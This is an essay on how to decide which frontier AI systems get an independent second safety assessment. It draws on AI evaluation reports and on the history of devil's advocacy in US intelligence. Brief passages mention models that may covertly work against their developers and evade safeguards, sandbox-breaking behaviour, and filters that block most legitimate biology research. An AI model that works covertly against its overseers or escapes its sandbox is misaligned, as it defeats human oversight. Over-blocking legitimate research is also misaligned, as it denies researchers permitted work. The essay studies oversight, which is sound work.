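# Deciding which frontier AI systems need an independent second assessment

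## What a second assessment is

In a second assessment of a frontier AI system, people who had no part in the first assessment reconsider the same question and are free to reach a different answer. A frontier AI system has general capability at or near the highest that exists at the time, and it includes the tools and safeguards around the underlying model. The company that trains the system, called the developer, normally tests it before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The decision about the system would ordinarily rest on that first assessment.

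Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Outside evaluators are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman says there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification. Someone therefore has to choose which systems get a second assessment and how thorough it should be.

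### One system from training to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra to the public on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the path to such a release into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests and closely monitors the model's behaviour in-house. During external deployment, customers get the model.

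During this process, the developer compares its test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still under development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

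OpenAI published its conclusions in a system card, the report that developers issue alongside a new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's commentary on that card, quotes the main ones: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, a level no previously released OpenAI model had reached.

SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested the model before its release. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent will help get a dangerous genetic sequence past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's biological classifiers (separate filters that block hazardous exchanges) switched off. According to SecureBio's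 *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the first variant of the new model refused 2.1% of them. After receiving the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused them all.

The finding was about what protection would remain if someone bypassed the filters, or if OpenAI turned them off for trusted customers. It did not mean that the public was about to get an unprotected model, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

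### Ability, harm and the two ways to be wrong

A capability assessment is a finding about what a system can do under stated conditions. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version.

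A hazard assessment covers what harm could follow, given the safeguards and the people who can use the system. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the developer Anthropic, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. One capability assessment can therefore cover both products, but each needs its own hazard assessment. Anthropic's published hazard assessments are written as arguments. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models (models whose aims diverge from what their developers intended) starts with a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. It then works through numbered claims about covert abilities, expected harm and the chance of stopping it, and ends with an overall judgment of risk.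 Two assessors could agree on every test score and still disagree about these claims.

Capability findings depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's full ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, lists the usual methods: better prompts, adjusted settings, extra training on the kind of task being tested, bypassing safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. Even with these methods, the Institute did not claim to get close to what a determined user could achieve, and it also described its results on the simulated network as a minimum. But a tester who tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will overstate the ability, so the Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

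An assessment can err by judging a dangerous system safe, which is a miss, or by judging a safe system dangerous, which is a false alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. If the model could do so, the second conclusion was a miss. A false alarm would occur if a developer declared a model a weapons risk because it scored well on questions about pathogens, when the questions only tested ordinary microbiology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research tasks. If the alarm behind a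 filter like that is false, researchers lose a useful tool with no gain in safety.

Weak elicitation mostly causes tests to miss capabilities that a model has. If the test is sound, a model that completes a hard task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails may only have had the wrong prompt. A developer's report that it did not find a capability is therefore weaker evidence than a report that it did.

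### Reading, rerunning and starting afresh

People call several different activities an "independent" assessment. The least demanding is reading what the developer has published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. This kind of comparison shows how far a reader can follow the developer's reasoning, but it doesn't involve testing the model.

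Reviewers can go much deeper than that. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff tried to train the model up to the High threshold to find out whether a malicious user could. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations beyond the major AI laboratories have the equipment and skill for such experiments. Over several weeks the reviewers received records of the tests and details of the training method, and made recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it turned down. Even in a review this serious, the reviewers made no measurements of their own. If OpenAI's training had failed to bring out some ability, they could at most have said that the method looked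 too weak to find it.

A rerun goes a step further, with the outsider running the developer's tests again using the same prompts and scoring. The outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation. Small differences in the score prove little, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

In a fresh assessment, the outsider answers the same question with methods it chooses itself, as SecureBio did. METR researchers tested Mythos 5.1, and their findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's risk in automating AI research was low. Only a rerun or a fresh assessment gives a second answer to the question, and in a rerun the developer has still chosen what to measure. Below, "second assessment" means a fresh assessment unless qualified.

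### Which errors each kind can catch

In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop frontier AI, distinguishes three purposes for outside work. *Confirmation* examines the developer's own assessment. *Robustness* examines the developer's safety claims using different methods. *Supplementation* provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The table is based on the Forum's account of what each can find.

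| Function | Form | Errors it can detect | Errors it can leave standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun of the developer's tests | Faulty implementation, biased scoring, results that hinge on one wording or setting | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Confirmation | Review of methods | Tests that measure the wrong thing, gaps in coverage, tests too easy or too hard to be informative | Faults that appear only when the tests run |
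| Confirmation | Review of the whole argument for safety | Selective evidence, circular reasoning, "no sign of danger" read as "safe" | Safeguards that work on paper and fail in use |
| Robustness | Open-ended testing by the outsider's own methods | Abilities and failures that the developer's tests did not probe | Whatever the outsider's methods miss |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing, in which testers attack the safeguards | Safeguards that give way under deliberate attack | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
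| Supplementation | Specialists design or run tests for the developer | Gaps in the developer's expertise | Errors in the developer's conclusions, which nobody re-examines |

The functions differ widely in how well they catch misses and false alarms. A faithful rerun won't catch a miss caused by weak elicitation, because it repeats the weak elicitation. A reviewer of methods may suspect the miss, but demonstrating it requires getting the ability out of the model, which is robustness work. Many false alarms are easier to expose. For example, a biologist who reads the questions can often tell whether they measure weapon-making or textbook knowledge.

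SecureBio's 2.1% result is an example of an error that a reviewer who read only documents would have missed. Based on the record of earlier models, the reviewer would have expected the new one to refuse every request, and only a test of that version could reveal the change.

The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and the scheme reflects their position. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and it says outright that outside assessments complement a company's internal processes without replacing them. Still, the scheme is a good guide to which method finds which mistake, and it describes the limits of each method candidly.

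### Audits, and outsiders who get there first

An audit of a developer checks whether the company does what it has promised, such as running the tests its policy requires and showing the results to the responsible people before the release. Compliance doesn't settle whether the company is right about the model, since it can follow every rule and still rely on a poor test, or break its own rules and still reach the correct conclusion. Audits and second assessments can overlap. *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, covers verifying their claims about safety and security as well as their practices, and an auditor who tests such a claim on the model itself is making a second assessment of that claim.

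An outside test can be mistaken for a second assessment when the developer never tested the same thing. The Forum mentions classified fields, where a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise. If only a government laboratory has tested a model's knowledge of a secret weapons technique, its finding is the first assessment, however independent the laboratory is. That finding may itself need a second assessment if a decision will depend on it.

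A single programme can mix all these activities. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, outsiders with some of the access that employees have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is confirmation. Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, which is closer to robustness. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which looks like supplementation. The label "independent assessors" covers all four, although their work could bear on a disputed finding in quite different ways.

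### Who the evaluators are, and what makes them independent

Government institutes such as the UK's can draw on national-security information that private bodies do not hold. Non-profits such as SecureBio and METR, which studies how far AI systems can act on their own, tend to specialise in particular dangers. Commercial evaluators range from the start-up Gray Swan to the consultancy Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Rival developers have the equipment and staff that most outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in the verdict.

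Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others. The first is organisational and financial independence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators not belong to the companies they assess, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on the findings. NPR reports that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, which seems to conflict with the second condition.

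A second assessment's independence also depends on its data and methods. An evaluator may collect its own evidence or work from the developer's, in which case an error in that evidence can affect both assessments. SecureBio chose its own methods but took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance out of the model. Those suggestions probably improved the elicitation, but they also made the assessment somewhat less independent.

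Assessments also differ in how much access assessors get, including time. SecureBio had four business days for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whereas 20 are often necessary according to an evaluators' standard. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are longer, but OpenAI may withhold information on grounds such as security and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher outside the programme complains that none of the four embedded assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects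 to deepen the relationships over time.

Better access can weaken an assessor's independence even without payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them.

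## How intelligence agencies chose which judgments to challenge

US intelligence agencies faced a similar choice in the 1970s. Their analysts regularly made judgments about foreign governments, and a wrong one could leave the United States unprepared for a war. After such a failure over the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973, officials spent more than a year discussing which judgments deserved a formal challenge, who should make it and how much effort it was worth. These discussions led to a proposal for three levels of scrutiny. James Marchio, a retired Air Force officer who later evaluated analysts' work for the Director of National Intelligence, reconstructs the episode from declassified memos in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (2023). ("IC" stands for Intelligence Community, the US intelligence agencies as a group.)

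### The failure of October 1973

American analysts had seen the preparations before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. A CIA report of 3 October relayed a Syrian officer's claim that his country was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. The next day, a joint report by the agencies acknowledged the Syrian build-up near the Golan Heights and the Egyptian exercises, but judged a major war unlikely in the immediate future. On the morning of the attack, the daily intelligence bulletin argued that war would make little sense for Egypt at that point in President Sadat's diplomacy and would be suicidal for the Syrian president.

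William Colby had become Director of Central Intelligence, the head of the CIA and coordinator of the other agencies, only a month earlier. On 27 October he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, accepting his view that the agencies had failed more at interpreting facts than at finding them. "Somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge," he wrote. An automatic challenge would begin without anyone first having to suspect an error.

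Colby's diagnosis shaped what followed. An agency that lacks facts can gather more with spies or satellites, but if it has misread the facts it has, it needs someone to reinterpret them. Similarly, an AI developer may never run the test that would reveal a dangerous ability, or it may run the test and explain the result away. The methods that the agencies went on to discuss mainly address the second kind of failure, because challenging a report doesn't produce new measurements.

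Colby told his staff to develop regular systems for keeping serious disagreements visible. He worried that managers would overrule them, or that analysts who agreed with each other would drown them out. In December 1973 the staff took interim recommendations to the United States Intelligence Board, where the heads of the agencies met. These included a forum to combat fixed mindsets and a "challenge mechanism" outside the agencies, meant for analysts who had watched a confrontation for so long that they no longer reacted to it. The covering memo predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but would quarrel over the details.

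### A year of objections

General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the Intelligence Community, immediately began experimenting with devil's advocates, people appointed to argue against the prevailing judgment. In January 1974 one of his staff played this role at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. By November, officials had tried the idea three times, including on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

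Graham suggested several ways to make the role permanent. The official drafting a paper could appoint someone to search earlier papers on the subject for weak points. If some agencies already disagreed, they could do the job themselves. Where everyone had agreed for years, an advocate could write an artificial dissent, which would go in an annex with a clear label.

The staff's Product Review Division spent most of 1974 studying whether any of this could work. Its main concern was the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the agencies on an important question, usually about the future. Until shortly before the war, an Office of National Estimates had drafted these papers, and a board of senior people had questioned each one from beginning to end. After the office was abolished, analysts who mostly wrote about current events took over the drafting. The division saw a possible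 weakness in this, since the people who had formed the current view were also writing the longer-range judgments, and other views had fewer chances to be included.

For the study, the division interviewed current and former managers of analysis, along with national intelligence officers, the senior officials responsible for estimates on particular regions or subjects. These were largely the people whose work would be challenged, so their opposition was predictable, but some of their objections were good.

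One objection to using a devil's advocate was that the role is artificial. Everyone knows that the advocate is acting, and the advocate tends to drift towards more extreme positions, so colleagues can dismiss the argument without thinking much about it. One former CIA official mentioned George Ball, who had questioned the Johnson administration's Vietnam policy from a senior post in the State Department. The official thought something like that might work once, but not in general. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) suggests that Ball's experience may have made officials more hesitant, because senior policymakers had repeatedly dismissed his arguments.

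A challenge would also delay some papers that the National Security Council needed very quickly. The interviewees disagreed about when an advocate would be most useful. Some wanted the challenge before anyone had written a draft, and others preferred to have a draft to attack. Many thought that analysts and their immediate supervisors should question judgments throughout the work, which would leave a separate challenger with little to do.

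Others asked what policymakers should do with the result. One officer asked whether the agencies should just tell policymakers to worry about the advocate's version, even if they had no grounds for believing it. George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, thought it would confuse policymakers. This objection is harder to dismiss than the complaint about time. An artificial dissent shows that the evidence can be explained another way, but that's true of almost any judgment, including correct ones, so the reader still needs to know how plausible the other explanation is.

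The critics made an exception for high stakes. A former head of CIA analysis said that if the idea had any merit, it was in cases where the outcome the minority feared would have very serious consequences for the United States. A former official of the Office of National Estimates wanted analysts to state their main judgment as firmly as the evidence allowed, and to add a worst-case analysis when the opposite outcome would be very damaging.

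The division listed many ways to organise a challenge, from an occasional consultant to a panel of three or four respected figures to a new office as large as the whole system of national intelligence officers. It observed that managers generally preferred the options least likely to affect their work. Anyone who negotiates the design of outside AI assessments with developers can expect the same preference from them.

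### Who should do the challenging

CIA's *Challenge Mechanism* (1974), a memo dated 27 November, proposes sending the challenge to the analyst instead of the policymaker, to avoid confusing policymakers. The purpose would be to alert an expert to something he might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. Marchio attributes the memo to Richard Shryock of the Product Review Division, who had led several reviews of intelligence failures.

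Shryock listed three occupational hazards that recurred in his reviews. Analysts discounted information that contradicted long-held convictions. Their individual doubts were left out of the collective view. They also followed daily reports so closely that they missed the larger picture.

If these were the causes, he argued, a second group of analysts with the same background and information would not help much, because it would share the first group's weaknesses. A challenger needed to know the subject well, but it mattered more that they approached it differently. He thought such people already worked throughout the agencies. They were former China or Near East specialists who had moved to other jobs, and young officers just back from a posting abroad.

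Under Shryock's procedure, anyone in the agencies, and perhaps even the readers of intelligence, could write a "challenge" memorandum when a paper seemed seriously misguided or weak. The memorandum would go to the paper's producer, who had no obligation to change anything. Shryock compared the procedure with a warning system that Colby had recently introduced, in which any part of the agencies could propose an alert to policymakers. The procedure didn't need a new office, since Colby could just announce it.

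The proposal is attractive because it costs little and relies on people who actually disagree, which avoids the artificiality. But unlike the automatic challenge Colby had asked for, it would work only when somebody outside the team noticed a problem and took the trouble to write. A widely accepted judgment might go unchallenged, even if an error would be disastrous.

Carver replied to the study in February 1975 with a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are, and that a permanent procedure for opposing them suggested a lack of confidence in the analysts. He too made an exception for papers in which an error could be disastrous, and he added those on which nearly everyone agreed. The head of another staff office proposed instead that Carver tell Colby which papers rested on evidence so uncertain that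 a challenge would help.

Meanwhile, another failure had strengthened the case for challenging judgments. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a Greek-sponsored coup there. The agencies' review, finished in January 1975, blamed their failure to foresee critical events partly on an assumption that reason would prevail in the end. Analysts had assumed much the same about Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The review recommended a system of devil's advocacy.

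### Wilson's three levels

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. He liked regular challenges as part of normal work but saw pitfalls in a separate institution for them, so he proposed a little scrutiny for every estimate and more for a selected few.

| Level | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting disagreement | Every estimate | The national intelligence officer makes sure that the paper represents and discusses minority views. He tells the director or the board about the main issues in dispute, if any, and how far the drafters considered contrary opinions. |
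| Devil's advocate | The paper is unusually significant for US interests and policies, or contains clearly controversial judgments, or would probably have very important adverse effects if wrong | The head of the national intelligence officers appoints a senior, experienced officer, who develops and represents the dissenting case for as long as work on the paper lasts and seeks out other dissenters. |
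| Written report | A mistaken estimate might do very serious damage to US interests | The national intelligence officer and the devil's advocate report in writing to the director or the board. |

The first level takes little effort because the officer responsible for an estimate already hears the arguments between agencies and only has to pass them on. The resulting record can help the director decide whether more work is worthwhile. But its usefulness depends on how willing the drafters are to report their disagreements, and it provides no information when nobody disagreed.

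For the second level, any one of the three conditions would normally be enough. The first and third are both about what is at stake, but a paper can meet one without meeting the other. An error in a paper on a very important subject may make little difference, perhaps because policymakers would act the same way regardless. But a paper on a minor country could do great harm if it led them to ignore a coming war there. The third condition is about the harm from an error, which is close to what a second assessment of an AI system is meant to prevent. None of the conditions requires evidence that the estimate is wrong.

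The second condition, controversy, selects papers on which the first assessors already disagree. It would probably have missed the judgments of early October 1973, when the published reports agreed that war was unlikely. The conditions about significance and harm would have covered the subject. But Wilson's procedure was for papers that the agencies prepared together, and a devil's advocate probably could not have kept up with a daily bulletin. So the time problem that managers had raised in 1974 remained for the kind of product that had failed.

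The proposal also left much to judgment. Wilson did not say what made significance "unusual" or controversy "clear". Carver, who had just argued against a formal devil's advocate, would decide which estimates qualified, and he supervised the officers who produced them. He knew the subjects well enough to choose sensibly, but he also had an interest in choosing few estimates. An AI developer that decides which of its own models outsiders may examine is in much the same position.

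The third level mostly adds accountability. An advocate may already be at work by then, but now he and the official he has been arguing with must both present their conclusions to the person who will rely on the estimate. A director who reads them can't later claim that nobody told him about the alternative.

Marchio found no record that Colby decided whether to adopt the proposal, or that the board discussed it again. Colby generally encouraged alternative views, so he may have let the officers apply parts of the proposal informally, but no document confirms that. The three levels apparently remained a plan, so there are no results to show whether Wilson's conditions would have selected the right papers.

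### From special cases to a general standard

The agencies kept returning to the idea. The best-known attempt, the 1976 Team B exercise on Soviet forces, resulted from outside political pressure, and Marchio found no link between it and Wilson's proposal. A CIA study of estimates in 1977 described one case in which a devil's advocate had been very useful. Several people interviewed for the study wanted to reserve the technique for important parts of an estimate where there was substantial uncertainty and debate. That is a stricter rule than Wilson's, under which either importance or controversy would have been enough to appoint an advocate.

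The same year, the agencies gained a standing body of reviewers, later known as the Senior Review Panel. Its first three members were an ambassador, a retired general and an academic, and it resembled the small panel of respected figures on the 1974 list of options. The panel reviewed major papers, especially those on problems with serious policy implications. It was also supposed to suggest alternative conclusions and help identify questions that merited competitive analysis, a more expensive method in which two teams separately answer the same question and then compare their answers.

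In March 1982 the director made the panel a separate entity under the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, to which the national intelligence officers belonged. CIA's *Senior Review Panel* (1982) gives the panel the task of assessing how relevant and timely the agencies' work on selected topics was. The panel could also look at an estimate's terms of reference before drafting was complete, when changes are easiest to make. The director wanted it to work with managers on a "non-adversarial" basis, which would help it get cooperation but was an odd instruction for a body that had started out partly as a devil's advocate.

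Later that year the council's chairman asked the panel whether estimates should use devil's advocacy more systematically. The members acknowledged its mixed record but thought it could make analysts examine the evidence more thoroughly and make readers more aware of the range of possible outcomes. They recommended trying it on one or two subjects first. They also said that the people who handled the daily material should do the work. This was nearly the opposite of Shryock's advice to look for people who didn't read every report. Insiders know the evidence in more detail, but they are more likely to share the assumption that needs questioning.

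The panel also graded past work. CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984) covers 46 estimates from the first halves of 1982 and 1983. The panel, which by then had four members, rated them extremely high for the validity of their forecasts and their usefulness to policymakers. The ratings may have been fair, but the panel reported to the official responsible for the estimates.

The next big push came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later the director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell", a small group meant to think unconventionally. Its papers were intended to provoke thought and were not presented as authoritative, which partly addresses the old worry about confusing policymakers. The Defense Intelligence Agency appointed its own devil's advocate. Marchio notes that a small unit outside the main analytic offices, working selectively on important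 issues, was close to the option officials had considered most acceptable in 1974.

The agencies later wrongly concluded that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress required the new Director of National Intelligence to encourage sound methods and conduct alternative analysis of intelligence conclusions. A presidential commission on the Iraq failure went further in 2005 and called for a formal system of competitive analysis. It wanted the challengers to be free to cause trouble, but warned them against always taking the harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

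Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for all analysis in 2007, required analysts to include alternative analysis where appropriate. It also required them to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making an argument explicit and testing it, as far as possible. Evaluators then scored papers against the standards. The directive gave every analyst some duty to consider alternatives, whereas Wilson had wanted a separate person to do so on selected papers.

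The scoring seemed to encourage analysts to use a technique just to get a better mark. Marchio, who led the revision of the directive, writes that this perceived incentive was one reason the reference to structured techniques was removed from the standard in 2015, though the requirement to consider alternatives stayed. AI rules that reward a developer for commissioning an outside test could create a similar incentive if nobody checks whether the test could have changed the decision.

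### Matching the technique to the problem

*A Tradecraft Primer*, a short CIA manual from 2009, begins its case for structured techniques with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. It describes 12 techniques in three groups. Analysts use diagnostic techniques to make their reasoning visible, contrarian techniques to challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques to look for possibilities that nobody has considered. Some techniques take much more work than others.

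A key assumptions check is one of the quickest ways to challenge a judgment. The analysts write down their conclusion and everything that must be true for it to hold, including things so obvious that nobody mentioned them. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it and what would make it false. The manual recommends doing this at the start of a project, when an hour or two may be enough, and again before the conclusion is final. In 1973 the list would have included the assumption that Egypt and Syria would not start a war they were likely to lose. If an AI developer has found no sign of a dangerous ability in a model, its list would include the assumption that the testers got the best performance out of the model.

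Devil's advocacy takes more effort. One or more people pick the assumptions most open to challenge, recheck the evidence for gaps or possible deception, and build the best case they can for a different explanation. The team may keep its conclusion and have better reasons for it. The manual advises devil's advocacy for a strongly held view on a question too important to get wrong. This is close to the situations Carver conceded in 1975, and analysts could still use a less demanding technique for everything else.

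In Team A/Team B, two groups of analysts each develop the case for one of two competing views, identify the information they lack, and argue their case in a debate before other analysts. Since this takes a lot of time and people, the manual suggests it for long-running policy questions, decisions with far-reaching consequences, or disputes that have blocked cooperation between agencies. It suits problems on which two serious views already exist. If everyone agrees, a devil's advocate is more natural, because a second team would have no position to defend.

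Other agencies adopted much of this scheme. The US Army's *RT Handbook*, a guide to "red teaming" (testing plans by taking an opponent's or outsider's view), lists the key assumptions check as a diagnostic technique, and devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B as contrarian techniques. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) was a reference for the agency's basic courses and was meant to accompany an earlier version of the CIA manual.

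### Whether the techniques improve judgment

Despite all this training, there is little evidence that the techniques help. RAND, a US research organisation, found in 2016 that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether structured techniques improved their analysis. It proposed periodic reviews of published papers to see how often analysts used the techniques and whether papers that used them met quality standards more often. RAND tried this on a small sample of papers from the CIA and other agencies and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Analysts choose when to use a technique, so the papers may have differed from the start, and covering more outcomes doesn't mean correctly predicting which one will happen.

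Even counting how often analysts use the techniques is difficult. As an evaluator, Marchio often couldn't tell from a finished paper whether its writer had used one, and interviews showed that some analysts had used one but left it out to make the paper easier to read. A comparison of papers with and without a visible technique would wrongly count these papers as not having used one. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst who did much to develop structured techniques, said in 2009 that they were still the exception even at the National Intelligence Council.

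Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who uses which method. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studied dissent in groups, tested the old complaint that a devil's advocate is only acting. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a group member who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an appointed advocate. The sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good solutions from the group than any of the advocates. In related work, Nemeth and other colleagues found that an advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for their original position.

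These results favour finding people who really disagree, as Shryock wanted, over appointing someone to pretend. But the experiments measured what people thought of during short discussions, so they can't show how often a senior officer who spends months on an estimate would find a real mistake. And when everyone agrees, a judgment may go unchallenged unless someone is appointed to argue against it.

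Researchers have also tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, a diagnostic technique that Heuer devised. The analyst lists all reasonable explanations and all the important evidence in a table, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should counter the habit of collecting support for a favoured explanation, because evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help to choose between them.

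Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a probability problem. Some had just been trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and used it; the others, from the same cohort, had no such training and worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. However, the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined the answers of several analysts.

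This result suggests that a more careful procedure doesn't necessarily improve a judgment. But the experiment used only one artificial task, and the analysts were new to the technique, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for experienced users or for the messier questions analysts meet at work. The gain from combining answers also depends on the analysts making different mistakes, because averaging won't remove a wrong assumption they all share.

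None of these studies tested how to choose which judgments to challenge. To test Wilson's conditions, an agency would have to challenge the papers that met them and a random sample of those that did not, then wait to see which judgments turned out wrong. If the challengers found serious errors as often in the random sample, the conditions would be a poor guide to which judgments were wrong, though they could still be a sensible guide to which mistakes would do the most harm.

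## Threat potential as a reason for a second assessment

Wilson wanted the closest scrutiny for estimates that could do very serious damage if wrong. For AI systems, the matching criterion is threat potential, which is how much harm a system could cause if it were more dangerous than first assessed.

Threat potential is the harm that could follow if the first assessment is wrong, which can differ from the harm that the assessment predicts. Suppose a developer concludes that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and releases it without filters. The predicted harm is close to zero, but the threat potential is high, because if the developer is wrong, the model would help anyone who asked. If the developer had concluded that the model could help, it would have added filters and restricted access. The predicted harm might then be higher, but the threat potential would be lower.

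A model's threat potential is separate from the chance that its developer has assessed it wrongly. A developer could easily misjudge how well a model summarises contracts, but the error would do little harm. A mistake about the model's ability to design a pathogen may be less likely but do far more harm.

The threat potential of a dangerous system is the expected harm if people rely on a mistaken finding that it is safe, minus the expected harm if they know the truth. If those harms are 100 units and 10 units, the threat potential is 90. But if the developer would use the same safeguards whatever the finding, the expected harm is 10 either way, and the threat potential is zero.

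The imagined error also has to be realistic. Otherwise someone could suppose that any chatbot might start a pandemic, and every system would qualify. A reasonable limit is one capability threshold above the one the developer says the model has reached.

### What makes an error costly

The severity of the harm a capability could cause matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. It is clear even before a model is tested that a mistake about such an ability would be disastrous.

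Access covers everyone who could use the capability, including people the developer meant to keep out. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes researchers who got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, though Anthropic could not establish whether they intended harm. An assessor who counts only approved users would therefore underestimate the threat potential. If the danger comes from the model's own actions, access also includes the computers and documents the model can reach.

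An error does less harm if the developer can reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the ability to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. It helps less with sudden, severe harm, and withdrawing a model won't erase a weapon design that somebody has already copied.

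The last part is how much the decision depends on this one finding. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic put lighter biology safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 because it judged that they couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. If that finding was wrong, the safeguards were too light. But the decision did not depend on the finding alone, because Anthropic also used monitoring to find and ban suspicious accounts.

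These parts can't be scored separately and added up. Releasing a harmless model is harmless even if the release can't be reversed, and a model that only 50 people can use may have a high threat potential if one of them works for a weapons programme.

### Why the costliest errors come first

The argument for choosing systems by threat potential assumes that first assessments are sometimes wrong. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months of contractor chats. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded its February verdict. The mistake concerned the safeguards, so even a perfect capability test would not have revealed it.

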